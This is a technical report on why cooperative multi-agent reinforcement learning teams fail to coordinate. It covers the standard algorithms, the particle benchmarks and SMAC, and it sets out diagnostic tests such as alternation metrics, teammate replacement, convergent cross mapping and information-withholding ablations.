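# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning often fails to produce cooperation, and how to find the cause

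## The setting, the algorithms and what counts as a failure to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At every time step, each agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent what the agents learn. In the cooperative case, the agents form a team, such as robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse. These teams often fail to work together even when training runs smoothly. Finding the cause starts with establishing what the task required of the agents and in what sense they failed, because researchers use "failure" to mean at least four different things.

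### Agents, policies and returns

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The usual notation is π(a | h), the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, where the history is the record of its own past observations and actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less:

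G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(h) is the expected return from history h onwards if the agents follow their policies. The value function Q(h, a) is the expected return from h onwards if the next action is a and the agents follow their policies after that.

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by nine items:

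- a set of agents;
- a set of states, meaning the true situations the world can be in, with a probability for each as the starting point;
- a set of actions for each agent (one action from every agent makes a joint action);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action;
- a single reward function, which gives the whole team one number for each state and joint action;
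- a set of observations for each agent;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to;
- a horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends;
- the discount factor.

The difficulty comes from two of these items together: all agents receive the same reward, whoever earned it, and each agent has to act on its own history without access to the state or its teammates' observations. The number of possible joint policies grows very fast with the number of steps. By Amato's formula, two agents, each with two actions and two observations, have about a billion deterministic joint policies over only four steps. Nobody searches such a space exhaustively, and Amato notes that no known learning algorithm is guaranteed to find the best joint policy under partial observability. It is therefore not unusual for a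 team to settle for less than the best policy, and knowing this does little to identify the cause.

Cooperation is behaviour that raises the team's return, including acts that bring the agent no immediate reward. Coordination is a dependence between the agents' actions that the task rewards, such as one agent going left because the other has gone right.

### Three families of algorithms

In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent method and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning (IQL) estimates a Q-value for each of the agent's own actions and picks the action with the highest value. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts the policy directly and clips its objective to discourage large policy changes in each update. Because the teammates are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, a problem called non-stationarity.

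The other two families use centralised training with decentralised execution, which means that training can use extra information but each agent afterwards acts on its own observations. One way to do this is with a centralised critic, a value estimator that takes joint information as input and is discarded after training. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which gives every agent its own critic with access to all agents' observations and actions. MAPPO combines a centralised critic with PPO.

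Value decomposition builds the team's Q-value from one Q-value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them up. QMIX combines them in more complicated ways with a mixing network, provided the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. In both methods, if each agent picks its own best action, the result is the best joint action according to the estimate. However, not every task has values that fit this form.

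Algorithms in all three families can use parameter sharing, in which all agents use and update the same network weights. Standard implementations of IPPO do this, as Amato points out, so "independent" in a results table often does not mean separate networks. Amato also reports that MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, and IPPO typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks, so a centralised critic does not guarantee better teamwork.

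### The particle tasks

Many experiments on cooperation use the particle environments (MPE), small two-dimensional tasks in which disc-shaped agents move among fixed landmarks. Lowe and colleagues released them with MADDPG, and the Farama Foundation maintains the current version. By default an episode lasts 25 steps, and agents and landmarks typically start at random positions between −1 and 1 on each axis, according to the overview page, Farama Foundation's *MPE*. The descriptions of the tasks sometimes differ from the source code on which agents receive which rewards, so it is worth reading both.

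In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent observes its own velocity and position and the relative positions of all landmarks and teammates. In the source code of Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, all agents receive the same global reward, which is the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to its nearest agent. Each agent also loses 1 point for every collision it is in. The local_ratio setting weights this individual penalty against the global reward, and the documentation page *Simple Spread* lists its default as 0.5. Two agents that collide thus receive less than the third, so the default task is not strictly a Dec-POMDP. Setting local_ratio to 0 makes the reward fully shared but also removes the collision penalty.

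Speaker-Listener has two agents, a speaker that cannot move and a listener that can move but cannot talk. The speaker observes only the colour of the goal landmark. According to Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener*, the listener observes its own velocity, the relative positions of the three landmarks and the speaker's message. Both agents receive the same reward, which is the negative of the squared distance from the listener to the goal. The documentation lists ten possible messages, but the environment's source code provides three, one for each landmark.

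In Simple Reference, both agents speak and listen. Each has a target landmark that only the other agent knows, and each chooses a movement and one of ten messages at every step. By default, Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference* bases half of an agent's reward on its own distance to its target and half on both agents' average distance to their targets. An agent's message directly helps only its partner, so the sender benefits from a useful message only through the shared half of its reward.

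Simple Tag is a predator-prey task in which three predators chase one prey around two obstacles. The prey is faster, with a top speed of 1.3 against the predators' 1.0. Each predator observes its own velocity and position, the relative positions of the obstacles and all other agents, and the prey's velocity, but not the velocities of its fellow predators. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*, every predator receives 10 points whenever any predator touches the prey, so a predator can collect the full reward while doing nothing. Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* describes the predators' reward as +10 for each collision with the prey, which reads as if only the predator that makes the catch earns the points. The prey loses 10 points per collision and additional points for leaving the area. Because the prey has its own reward, the predators form a Dec-POMDP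 team only if the prey's policy stays fixed.

### Four outcomes that go by the name of failure

The plainest failure to cooperate is a low team return. When Lowe and colleagues trained Speaker-Listener with several standard single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. The current code penalises squared distance to the goal. Under that reward, the middle is the best place for a listener that knows nothing about the goal, because the centroid of three equally likely landmarks has the smallest average squared distance to them. The listener is therefore responding sensibly to a useless message, and the speaker gains nothing by improving a message that the listener ignores.

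A team can also earn a high return without coordination. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) examined a predator-prey pursuit task with convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology that tests whether one time series influences another. The agents performed well, but the method detected no coordinated behaviour between them. Predators that each run straight at the prey may catch it often enough without responding to one another. This counts as a failure only if the team is meant to do more than earn a high return.

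Stable but selfish behaviour arises when agents have individual rewards. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes social dilemmas as situations in which individual and collective rationality conflict. Suppose that each of two agents can help the other, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If both help, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. But whatever its partner does, each agent gets 1 more by not helping, so two competent learners will tend to settle at 0 each. Training has converged and the learning algorithm has worked correctly. A strictly shared reward prevents this dilemma because the agents have no separate interests, but a team can still get stuck in a poor joint habit that no agent can improve by changing alone.

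The last outcome appears only when someone changes the team. With three messages and three landmarks, Speaker-Listener has six equally good one-to-one codes, and each trained pair settles on one by chance. An arbitrary shared choice like this is called a convention. If all six codes are equally likely, a listener paired with a speaker from another team will go to the right landmark one time in three on average, which is no better than guessing, even though both original pairs coordinate perfectly. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with new partners as a separate challenge. It doesn't matter for a team that will only ever run as trained.

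### Why a training curve does not reveal the cause

A training curve plots the team's return against the amount of training, and different faults can produce the same curve. In Speaker-Listener, for example, the curve may rise and then go flat at the return the team would get if the listener stood in the middle. The cause could be a coding error that drops the message on its way to the listener, a badly chosen learning rate, or a speaker that never tries out different messages for long enough. It could also be credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action earned the reward. Lowe and colleagues suspected something like this, since a speaker that sends the right symbol still loses reward if the listener walks the wrong way. Or each agent may keep changing how it acts before the other has adapted.

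Learning methods can produce similar returns even when their agents behave differently. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces STAT, a test environment in which agents choose tasks at different places. When several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others must idle for one step. In 121 of 276 pairwise comparisons between learning methods, the average returns were within 1% of each other. Of those 121 pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in how often agents chose the same task, and 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling.

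They also retrained three methods with a penalty for every agent that lost such a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN, a Q-learning method with a factorised network, by 11.7% for QMIX and by 3.8% for IQL, while the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4% for each. This gap is partly due to the environment, because a conflict in STAT delays the loser by only one step and so hardly affects the return. In a task where conflicts did more harm, the return curve would show more of their effect.

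An average can also hide rare failures. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) note that trained teams can violate safety requirements that the reward does not express. Their method searches for states in which the agents' estimates of the achievable return differ by more than a set threshold. Across four benchmarks, it found more failures than random testing or a genetic search did in most of the configurations they tried.

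### The order of elimination

The cause has to be found by elimination, and some checks only make sense after others. The first step is to measure whether the agents respond to one another at all and which of the four outcomes has occurred. One measure is rarely enough. In a simulated warehouse, Cardei and colleagues found that MAPPO agents almost never got in each other's way, with 0.16% of movements cancelled against 2.27% for IPPO. But the MAPPO agents avoided collisions largely by getting little done, making only 0.12 deliveries per episode against IPPO's 2.7.

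The next possible causes are the task and the reward. If one agent can earn nearly the whole return alone, the task is enough to explain the lack of coordination, and the learning process need not be at fault. If the reward favours selfish behaviour, a better algorithm will only find the selfish policy sooner.

The report next covers tuning, random seeds, coding errors and architecture, because each can look like a deeper problem. For example, a listener whose network never receives the message will look just like one that failed to learn what the messages mean, and improving exploration won't help it.

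Non-stationarity, credit assignment and exploration are worth testing only after that. To test one of them, the experimenter changes it, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the behaviour changes. Non-stationarity is the simplest to test. If the experimenter freezes the teammates' policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as Amato explains, and any trouble it still has cannot come from its teammates' learning. Swapping one algorithm for another is a much weaker test, because two algorithms usually differ in several ways. Cardei and colleagues say that most of their own comparisons between methods are observational and should not be read as causal explanations. Several causes can be at work in the same team, so even a clean intervention that helps shows only that its target was part of the problem, and the other suspected causes still need their own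 tests.

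## Test whether the agents respond to one another

A team can earn a high return without coordination, yet researchers often infer cooperation from the return. For example, *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared several algorithms on Simple Tag. It attributed the slightly higher reward of the MADDPG predators to better cooperation than among predators trained with DQN, a single-agent deep Q-learning method. But predators that had each become better at chasing would produce the same curve. The prey was also learning, and the predators' reward fell whenever it got better at dodging, so a prey that dodged less well would produce the same curve too.

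Better evidence comes from what the agents do during an episode. The tests that take the least work need only recorded episodes. Others need new episodes in which the experimenter changes a teammate, and those that take the most work need new training runs.

### Counting events in recorded episodes

Cardei and colleagues start from the moments when one agent's best choice depends on another's, such as when two free agents each pick a task. At these moments, the experimenter counts conflicts, completed joint actions and wasted steps, and measures how evenly the agents share the work. The experimenter should then divide each count by the number of opportunities, because busier agents have more chances to conflict. When Cardei and colleagues added tasks to their STAT environment, the return generally rose and so did the number of conflicts, but conflicts per task changed much less and sometimes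 fell.

Agents with similar returns also behaved differently in level-based foraging, a grid task in which several agents must load some food items together. With two agents that could see the whole grid, MAPPO had a return of 0.984 and IQL 0.994, but the IQL agents made 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected it at a 16% higher rate.

A count is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Simple Spread, three agents that each head for a random landmark will cover all three landmarks 22% of the time (6 of 27 cases), so a trained team has to do clearly better than that. Even full coverage does not prove that the agents respond to one another, because agent 1 may have learned to always take landmark 1, agent 2 landmark 2 and agent 3 landmark 3, whatever their teammates do.

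### Turn-taking and the random baseline

Some tasks require agents to take turns, for example when robots share a narrow aisle. An agent's total reward does not show whether they do, because it does not record when the agent earned it. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes alternation metrics for such tasks and tests them in the Honey-Jar Game. Each of n agents starts two steps away from a jar and in every round either moves one step or stays. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if all n arrive together, none gets anything. Each agent seeks its own reward rather than a shared team reward.

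Their main metric, CALT, looks at every run of n consecutive episodes and gives it the score

[Σ(n − Y) / n(n − 1)] × (f / τ)²

Y is the number of agents that reach the jar in an episode, and the sum runs over the n episodes. f is the number of agents that reach the jar at least once, and τ is the total number of arrivals. The first factor falls when agents arrive together, and the second falls when the same agents keep arriving. CALT is the average score over all such runs, and it equals 1 if every agent wins alone exactly once in each run.

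Suppose there are three agents, and B wins, then C wins, then A and B tie. The first factor is (2 + 2 + 1)/6, or 0.83. The three agents make four arrivals in total, so the second factor is (3/4)², or 0.56. The score is the product of the two factors, 0.47.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with agents that chose at random, and found that the Q-learners were worse at taking turns. On CALT, a measure of turn-taking, two Q-learners scored 0.322 and two random agents scored 0.486. With five agents the scores were 0.062 and 0.243, and with ten they were 0.048 and 0.111. The Q-learners' score rose early in training, then fell below the random agents' score as the learners stopped exploring.

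Conventional measures did not reveal this. Reward fairness, the lowest total payoff of any agent divided by the highest, was 0.962 for five Q-learners. Equal totals can come from constant ties, or from one agent winning for a long time and then another. Random play also looks fair by such ratios. Among five random agents, the one with the fewest solo wins had 93% as many as the one with the most. Because chance alone may produce a score of 0.9, it is worth running a random baseline for any coordination measure.

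Most of these learners stored their values in a table, but one check with a deep Q-network and three agents gave a similar CALT of 0.126, against 0.359 for random play. All the results come from one game and one set of training settings, and Papadopoulos and colleagues present them as a documented failure case rather than as evidence against Q-learning in general. When a team shares its reward, one agent that wins every episode earns the group as much as a perfect rotation does, so a low alternation score is a fault only if the task itself rewards taking turns.

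### Disagreement between value estimates

Agents that learn Q-values offer another cheap signal. If all agents receive the same reward, their estimates of the return from a given situation should be roughly equal. Gross and colleagues measure the disagreement at a state s by adding up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − max Qⱼ(oⱼ, a)|, summed over all pairs i < j

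Here oᵢ is agent i's observation, and each maximum is over that agent's own actions. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and its only teammate's is 20, D is 80. A Q-value gap occurs when D exceeds a threshold. By default, Gross and colleagues set this threshold at the 90th percentile of the values of D at the start of 25 calibration episodes. Their method, DisQ, computes D for many possible starting states and runs only the episodes that start with a gap. Computing D takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

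An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in the bottom 5% of what that team earned from random starting states. In Speaker-Listener with separate networks, 11.4% of the episodes that DisQ selected from random starts were failures. When a genetic search proposed the starts, the share rose to 22.7%. The method did worse in Simple Spread with three agents that shared one network, where only 3.4% of the episodes it selected were failures.

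It also misses many failures. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks and found 291 failures. A gap was present at the start of 22% of these, appeared later in 60% and never appeared in the remaining 18%. With a shared network, a gap never appeared in 74% of failures.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a reward threshold does not distinguish coordination failures from failures caused by one agent acting poorly, so they checked whether the listener in Speaker-Listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark. With separate networks, this happened in 99.2% of failures, but also in 64.4% of the other episodes. Failures make up 5% of all episodes, so the overall rate is about 66%. A listener that ignored the message would be wrong two times in three, or 67%. The two agents therefore seem to have barely communicated, whether or not the episode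 counted as a failure.

This changes what the gap probably means in that task. The speaker observes only the goal's colour, so its initial estimate can take just three values. Most of the variation in D must therefore come from the listener's estimate, which depends on where the listener starts. Some of the selected episodes may simply have had difficult starting positions.

The gap is most useful for finding rare bad episodes to replay and inspect. It requires well-trained agents that each estimate the whole return, as in IQL. In VDN and QMIX, the individual values are components of a team value and need not agree. MAPPO's critic does not estimate a value for each action.

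### Replacing teammates

These measures are purely observational, so they cannot show that one agent's behaviour depends on another's. A simple intervention is to replace some of the trained agents and run the team again.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, ran this test in a task they designed, the Prediction Game. Four agents act at the same time, each choosing an action and predicting what the others will choose. They all receive the same reward, based on the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent observes its two neighbours' previous actions, so success seems to require watching the others and working out what they will do next.

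The agents learned with IPPO and did not share parameters. Some had a recurrent network, which let them remember earlier steps, and others did not. Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" versions that received no observations, not even of their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four trained agents with scripted ones and measured the score again without further training.

| Agents | Original team | Two agents replaced |
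|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only (blind) | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither (blind) | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others in the original team. They could do so because the task has an easy way out: if every agent settles on a fixed pattern of actions during training, the others can learn to predict the pattern without looking. The agents with observations appear to have taken the same way out. Tessera and colleagues estimated the mutual information between observations and actions, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and found it to be low. (*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, an audit of 37 scenarios, uses information measures to examine the tasks themselves.)

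The scripted replacements repeated one action for a few steps and then moved on to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. They started each episode at a random point in the cycle. The score was likely to fall because no agent had trained with such partners, so it is more informative to compare agents that could see the new partners with agents that could not. The two groups scored about the same after the replacement, with overlapping confidence intervals, so seeing their partners gave the agents no detectable advantage.

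Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch with two of these scripted partners in the team. The starting point of the cycle now changed from episode to episode, so no fixed pattern could work. Agents with memory learned to identify and predict the cycle, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information between observations and actions was also much higher. The same kind of network and learning algorithm could therefore learn to respond to others when the task required it. However, only two agents were learning instead of four, so each faced a more stable environment. The experiment covers only IPPO without parameter sharing.

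In other tasks, a drop after a replacement can mean that the agents do respond to one another. A listener paired with an unfamiliar speaker fails because it interprets the message using its old code, whereas the agents in the Prediction Game failed because they did not respond to what they saw. The replacement test shows that a team depends on particular partners, but a separate test is needed to determine whether its members react to one another during an episode.

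### Measuring influence: the predator-prey experiment

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues tried to measure this reaction directly in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (2018). Their task resembled Simple Tag, with three predators that shared the reward for every catch. The prey had a 25% higher top speed and 33% greater acceleration than the predators, which made it very hard for a single predator to catch.

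They compared three kinds of predator. "Chasers" followed a script and always accelerated straight towards the prey, so they could not coordinate and provided a lower bound. "Spring" predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs constrained their positions and velocities relative to one another, so each one's movement depended on the others. They provided an upper bound. The third kind learned with MADDPG, as did the prey in all three conditions. Training lasted 100,000 episodes.

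To measure influence, Barton and colleagues used convergent cross mapping. The basic idea of this ecological method is that if predator A influences predator B, then B's path contains traces of A's movements, and an analyst can use B's path to work out where A was. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, describe the procedure, which for two predators goes as follows:

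1. Record the positions of both predators at every time step.
2. Choose a time T and take B's position at T and at a few earlier steps.
3. Search the recording for other times at which B's recent path was most similar.
4. Look up where A was at those times. The average of these positions, with more weight on the closest matches, is the estimate of where A was at T.
5. Repeat this for many values of T and calculate the correlation between the estimated and the true positions.
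6. Repeat the whole calculation with longer and longer parts of the recording. If A influences B, the correlation should rise as closer matches become available. This rise is the "convergence" in the method's name.

Two predators that both follow the prey will move in similar ways even if they ignore each other, so the method could show influence where there is none. Barton and colleagues therefore replaced one predator at test time with an object that moved like a double pendulum and did not pursue the prey. If the other predators were coordinating with their teammate, replacing it should have changed how they moved.

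The Chasers had a mean reward of 1.85, the Spring predators 4.29 and the MADDPG predators 13.70. Barton and colleagues label these figures as log-scaled but also describe the MADDPG reward as roughly ten times higher. These descriptions conflict, because on a natural log scale the difference between 1.85 and 13.70 would be a factor of about 140,000. The ranking is clear either way, but the size of the MADDPG predators' advantage is uncertain.

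The measured influence did not follow this ranking. The pendulum strongly influenced the Spring predators and had no detectable influence on the Chasers. The MADDPG predators, which scored far higher than either, had an influence score very close to the Chasers'. It may have been slightly higher, but Barton and colleagues considered the difference too small to draw a firm conclusion from. Strong influence also does not guarantee success, since the Spring predators reacted strongly to one another but caught the prey much less often than the MADDPG predators did.

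The experiment shows convincingly that a high score does not require much influence of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the MADDPG predators did not coordinate at all, partly because Barton and colleagues recorded only ten test episodes per condition. Each test episode also lasted 2,000 steps, because the method needs long recordings, while training episodes had lasted 25. Any coordination the predators had learned for the first 25 steps would have taken up just over 1% of a test episode, and for much of the rest they may have faced situations they had never met in training.

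Replacing a teammate with a pendulum is a more serious problem. The MADDPG predators had trained with teammates that chased the prey, so they may have coordinated with such teammates but ignored one that swung about aimlessly. The Spring predators could not ignore it, because their script made them react to anything in a teammate's place. A fairer replacement would still chase the prey, but differently, for example by always approaching from the left.

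Convergent cross mapping can also detect influence where there is none. *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* found that it often did so between simulated disease strains that did not affect each other, particularly when they rose and fell in step. Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, added time lags to deal with such synchrony, but Yuan and Shou show that the lags do not always help. False detections cannot explain the low result for MADDPG, but noise could, because strong noise disrupted the detection of a real link in Yuan and Shou's simulations.

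In a follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018), Barton, Waytowich and Asher suggested rewarding agents for influencing one another during training. They did not test the idea, and they expected that maximizing influence would probably make the agents react to each other and ignore the task.

Ecologists rely on recordings largely because they often cannot experiment on an ecosystem. Yuan and Shou define a cause by what happens when someone changes it from outside, which is easy to do in a simulator. The experimenter can take a recorded observation, alter only the part that describes a teammate, and see whether the agent's action probabilities change. If they do, the agent is sensitive to its teammate, but that sensitivity may not help the team. To test whether it helps, the experimenter can run whole episodes in which each agent receives its teammates'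 positions from some other episode. If the return stays the same, the team was not using that information. If the return falls, the team probably was using it, although implausible combinations of positions can also lower the return by confusing an agent.

### Which test to run first

The following order puts the cheap tests first and avoids the expensive ones where possible.

1. Switch off learning and exploration and record a few hundred episodes of the same length as in training. Do the same with random agents and with scripted agents that perform the task sensibly but ignore each other, like the Chasers. Compare the event counts, and add an alternation metric if the task requires turns. If the trained team coordinates no better than the scripted one by these counts, there is no sign of coordination, however high its return. The next thing to check is whether the task requires any.

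2. If the counts are better, scramble what each agent observes of its teammates. An unchanged return means that the agents follow a fixed division of labour. This is good enough for a team that will always work together under the same conditions.

3. Replace one agent at a time. If an agent that does nothing can take its place without loss, the team did not need the original. If an agent from a training run with another seed causes a large drop, the team relies on a convention. Scrambling the observations, as in step 2, then helps to tell a mismatched code from a habit that ignores the partner.

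4. Use convergent cross mapping only if the influence is likely to build up over many steps and the simpler interventions leave the matter open. It needs scripted teams as lower and upper bounds, and a replacement agent that behaves enough like a real teammate.

5. If the agents still do not respond to one another, train new ones with scripted partners whose behaviour varies between episodes. Agents that now learn to respond have an adequate network and learning algorithm, and the trouble lies in the original task or in the agents all learning at once. Agents that still fail to respond, although the new task rewards it, point to the tuning, the code or the architecture, as the agents without memory did in the Prediction Game.

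## Check that the task requires cooperation

Agents that never respond to one another may still have learned their task well. A shared reward gives them a common goal, but they may be able to reach it by working independently or by leaving all the work to one agent.

*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) separates tasks that admit cooperation from tasks that require it. A task admits cooperation if the agents help each other in at least one successful run, and requires it if they do so in every successful run within the time limit. For a grid game, the Laser Learning Environment, the paper checks this with a SAT solver, which either finds a solution to a set of logical constraints or proves that there is none. If successful runs exist, but the solver proves that there are none without help, the task requires cooperation.

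Most tasks are too complicated for such a proof. A simpler test is Required Cooperation, which a task passes if no agent could complete it alone. *MEAL* (2025) builds tasks of this kind from Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup. In its forced-coordination setting, agents can't enter each other's parts of the kitchen. At least one step of the work, such as getting onions to the pot or soup to the delivery point, is out of each agent's reach, so the agents have to pass items across a counter.

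How well return measures cooperation depends on the task. Molinghen and colleagues describe a study by Biswas and colleagues that compared two Overcooked kitchens. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams with similar rewards differed substantially in how much their agents helped each other. Reward and help rose together in the kitchen that required cooperation.

A task can also need several agents without needing them to respond to one another. For example, Simple Spread needs three agents, but they can cover every landmark if each is assigned a fixed one. A different test is needed to find out whether the agents must watch each other.

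### Withhold information and retrain

The experimenter withholds some information from the agents, trains a new team from scratch and measures how much return it loses. Four versions are useful:

| Version | What each agent receives | What it means if the return barely falls |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Only its current observation | The agents need not remember anything |
| Teammates hidden | Everything except its teammates' positions, actions and messages | The agents need not watch one another |
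| Open-loop | Only the time step and its own number | A fixed sequence of actions is enough |
| Blind | Nothing | The agents do not even need a clock |

The loss is easiest to interpret as a share of what the full team gained by learning:

share lost = (J_full − J_withheld) / (J_full − J_random)

J is a team's mean return. Suppose the full team earns 50, a team whose agents cannot see their teammates earns 46, and random agents earn 10. Hiding the teammates then removes 4 of the 40 points the full team gained over random agents, or 10%.

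The agents must be retrained for this test, because scrambling a finished team's observations, as in the previous section, shows only what that team uses. Its agents may rely on their teammates' positions even though an equally good policy ignores them, and only retraining gives the agents a chance to find that policy. The new team should have the same amount of training, the same number of seeds and its own tuning. If the agents share one network, each also needs its own number as an input, since identical blind agents could not divide the work.

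A small loss is stronger evidence than a large one. A blind team that does well shows that the task does not require observations, but one that does badly may have failed to learn a policy that would have worked.

When hiding the teammates barely lowers performance, there is no cooperation failure for a better algorithm to fix. The experimenter can accept the team as it is or change the task, for example by randomising the starting positions or giving one agent information that another needs.

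### StarCraft battles without observations

The best-known case of this problem is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for years perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents. Each agent controls one army unit, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. SMAC has 14 scenarios, or maps, and each one starts with the same units in the same places every time.

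If a task always starts in the same state and nothing in it happens by chance, the same actions always lead to the same events, so a fixed list of actions for each agent can be optimal. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how close SMAC came to this by training MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only the time step and their own agent number when acting. The critic and the mixing network still had access to the full state during training.

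On some maps, such as 2s3z and 3s5z, the open-loop MAPPO agents won as often as agents with full observations. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m, they did much worse but still won many battles. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. Open-loop policies did significantly worse overall, so observations helped, but agents could win many battles without them.

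A failed ablation proves little, as the map 2c_vs_64zg shows. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing there, but open-loop QMIX did well. Anyone who had tried only MAPPO would have concluded that the map required observations.

Ellis and colleagues also predicted the team Q-values of trained QMIX agents from the time step alone, with every feature of the state and observations masked. For most of an episode, the error was only 5–10% of the mean Q-value.

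SMACv2 draws the units and their starting positions at random for every episode. No open-loop policy learned to play any of its maps well. This shows that agents have to use their observations, but not necessarily what they observe about their teammates. Enemy health was the most informative single feature for predicting Q-values, though masking all information about allies also made the predictions noticeably worse.

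A task comes closer to requiring cooperation when it has what Ellis and colleagues call meaningful partial observability. This means that one agent observes something that matters for another agent's action, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observations. They built this into a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. QMIX and MAPPO achieved little in this variant, but in several cases they came close to solving it when every agent could see the enemies within its range. The missing information was clearly valuable, but it is less clear how much of it a better team could recover, because the agents have no explicit way to communicate.

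A more extreme example is MaBrax, a set of simulated robots in which different agents control different body parts. The robot has to move forward, and each agent normally observes its own joint angles and velocities and those of its immediate neighbours. In the study that introduced the Prediction Game, Tessera and colleagues withheld all of this and the time step, and they report that the blind agents still earned "non-trivial" returns on several robots, though not necessarily as high as those of agents that could see. Some of the return on these robots therefore reflects no coordination through observations, so the blind team's return is a better baseline than zero.

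### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended this kind of test to 37 scenarios from seven groups of tasks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with both recurrent and feed-forward networks, the latter having no memory. They ran ten seeds for every combination, tuned the training settings for each scenario, and did not share parameters between agents. In the first version of Overcooked, they used only IPPO, because the agents can see everything and a centralised critic adds nothing.

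To test whether memory helps, they subtracted the feed-forward team's return from that of the recurrent team with the same seed and algorithm. They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and ranks of these differences, to check whether the recurrent teams did reliably better.

The other measures use information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. Conditional mutual information is the further reduction in uncertainty from also learning X:

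I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Let oᵢ be agent i's current observation, aᵢ its current action and hᵢ its history up to the previous step. In practice, the hidden state of the recurrent network or a short window of recent steps stands in for the history. There are four main measures:

- **Memory use**, HAR = I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ): how much an agent's history reveals about its action beyond what its current observation reveals.
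- **Private information flow**, PIF = I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ): how much agent i's history and observation reveal about agent j's action beyond what j's own history and observation reveal.
- **Same-step action coupling**, AA = I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ): how much one agent's action reveals about the other's at the same step, given both observations.
- **Directed influence**, DAI = the average over all time steps of I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ): how much agent i's past reveals about j's next action beyond what j's own past reveals.

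Each value is a fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains without the extra information, so it lies between 0 and 1. A directed influence of 0.15 means that knowing the teammate's past removes 15% of that remaining uncertainty.

Coupling can be high even when there is no directed influence. For example, suppose two robots are always on opposite sides and swap at every step, but their observations do not show whose turn it is. One robot's action then reveals the other's exactly, so the coupling is 1. But each robot's next action also follows from its own last action, so its partner's past adds no information and the directed influence is 0.

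These estimates can be above zero by chance. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. A scenario passed on a measure if the original value was higher than the mean of the shuffled values. For memory, they also required the return to increase significantly.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory pays | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
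|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |
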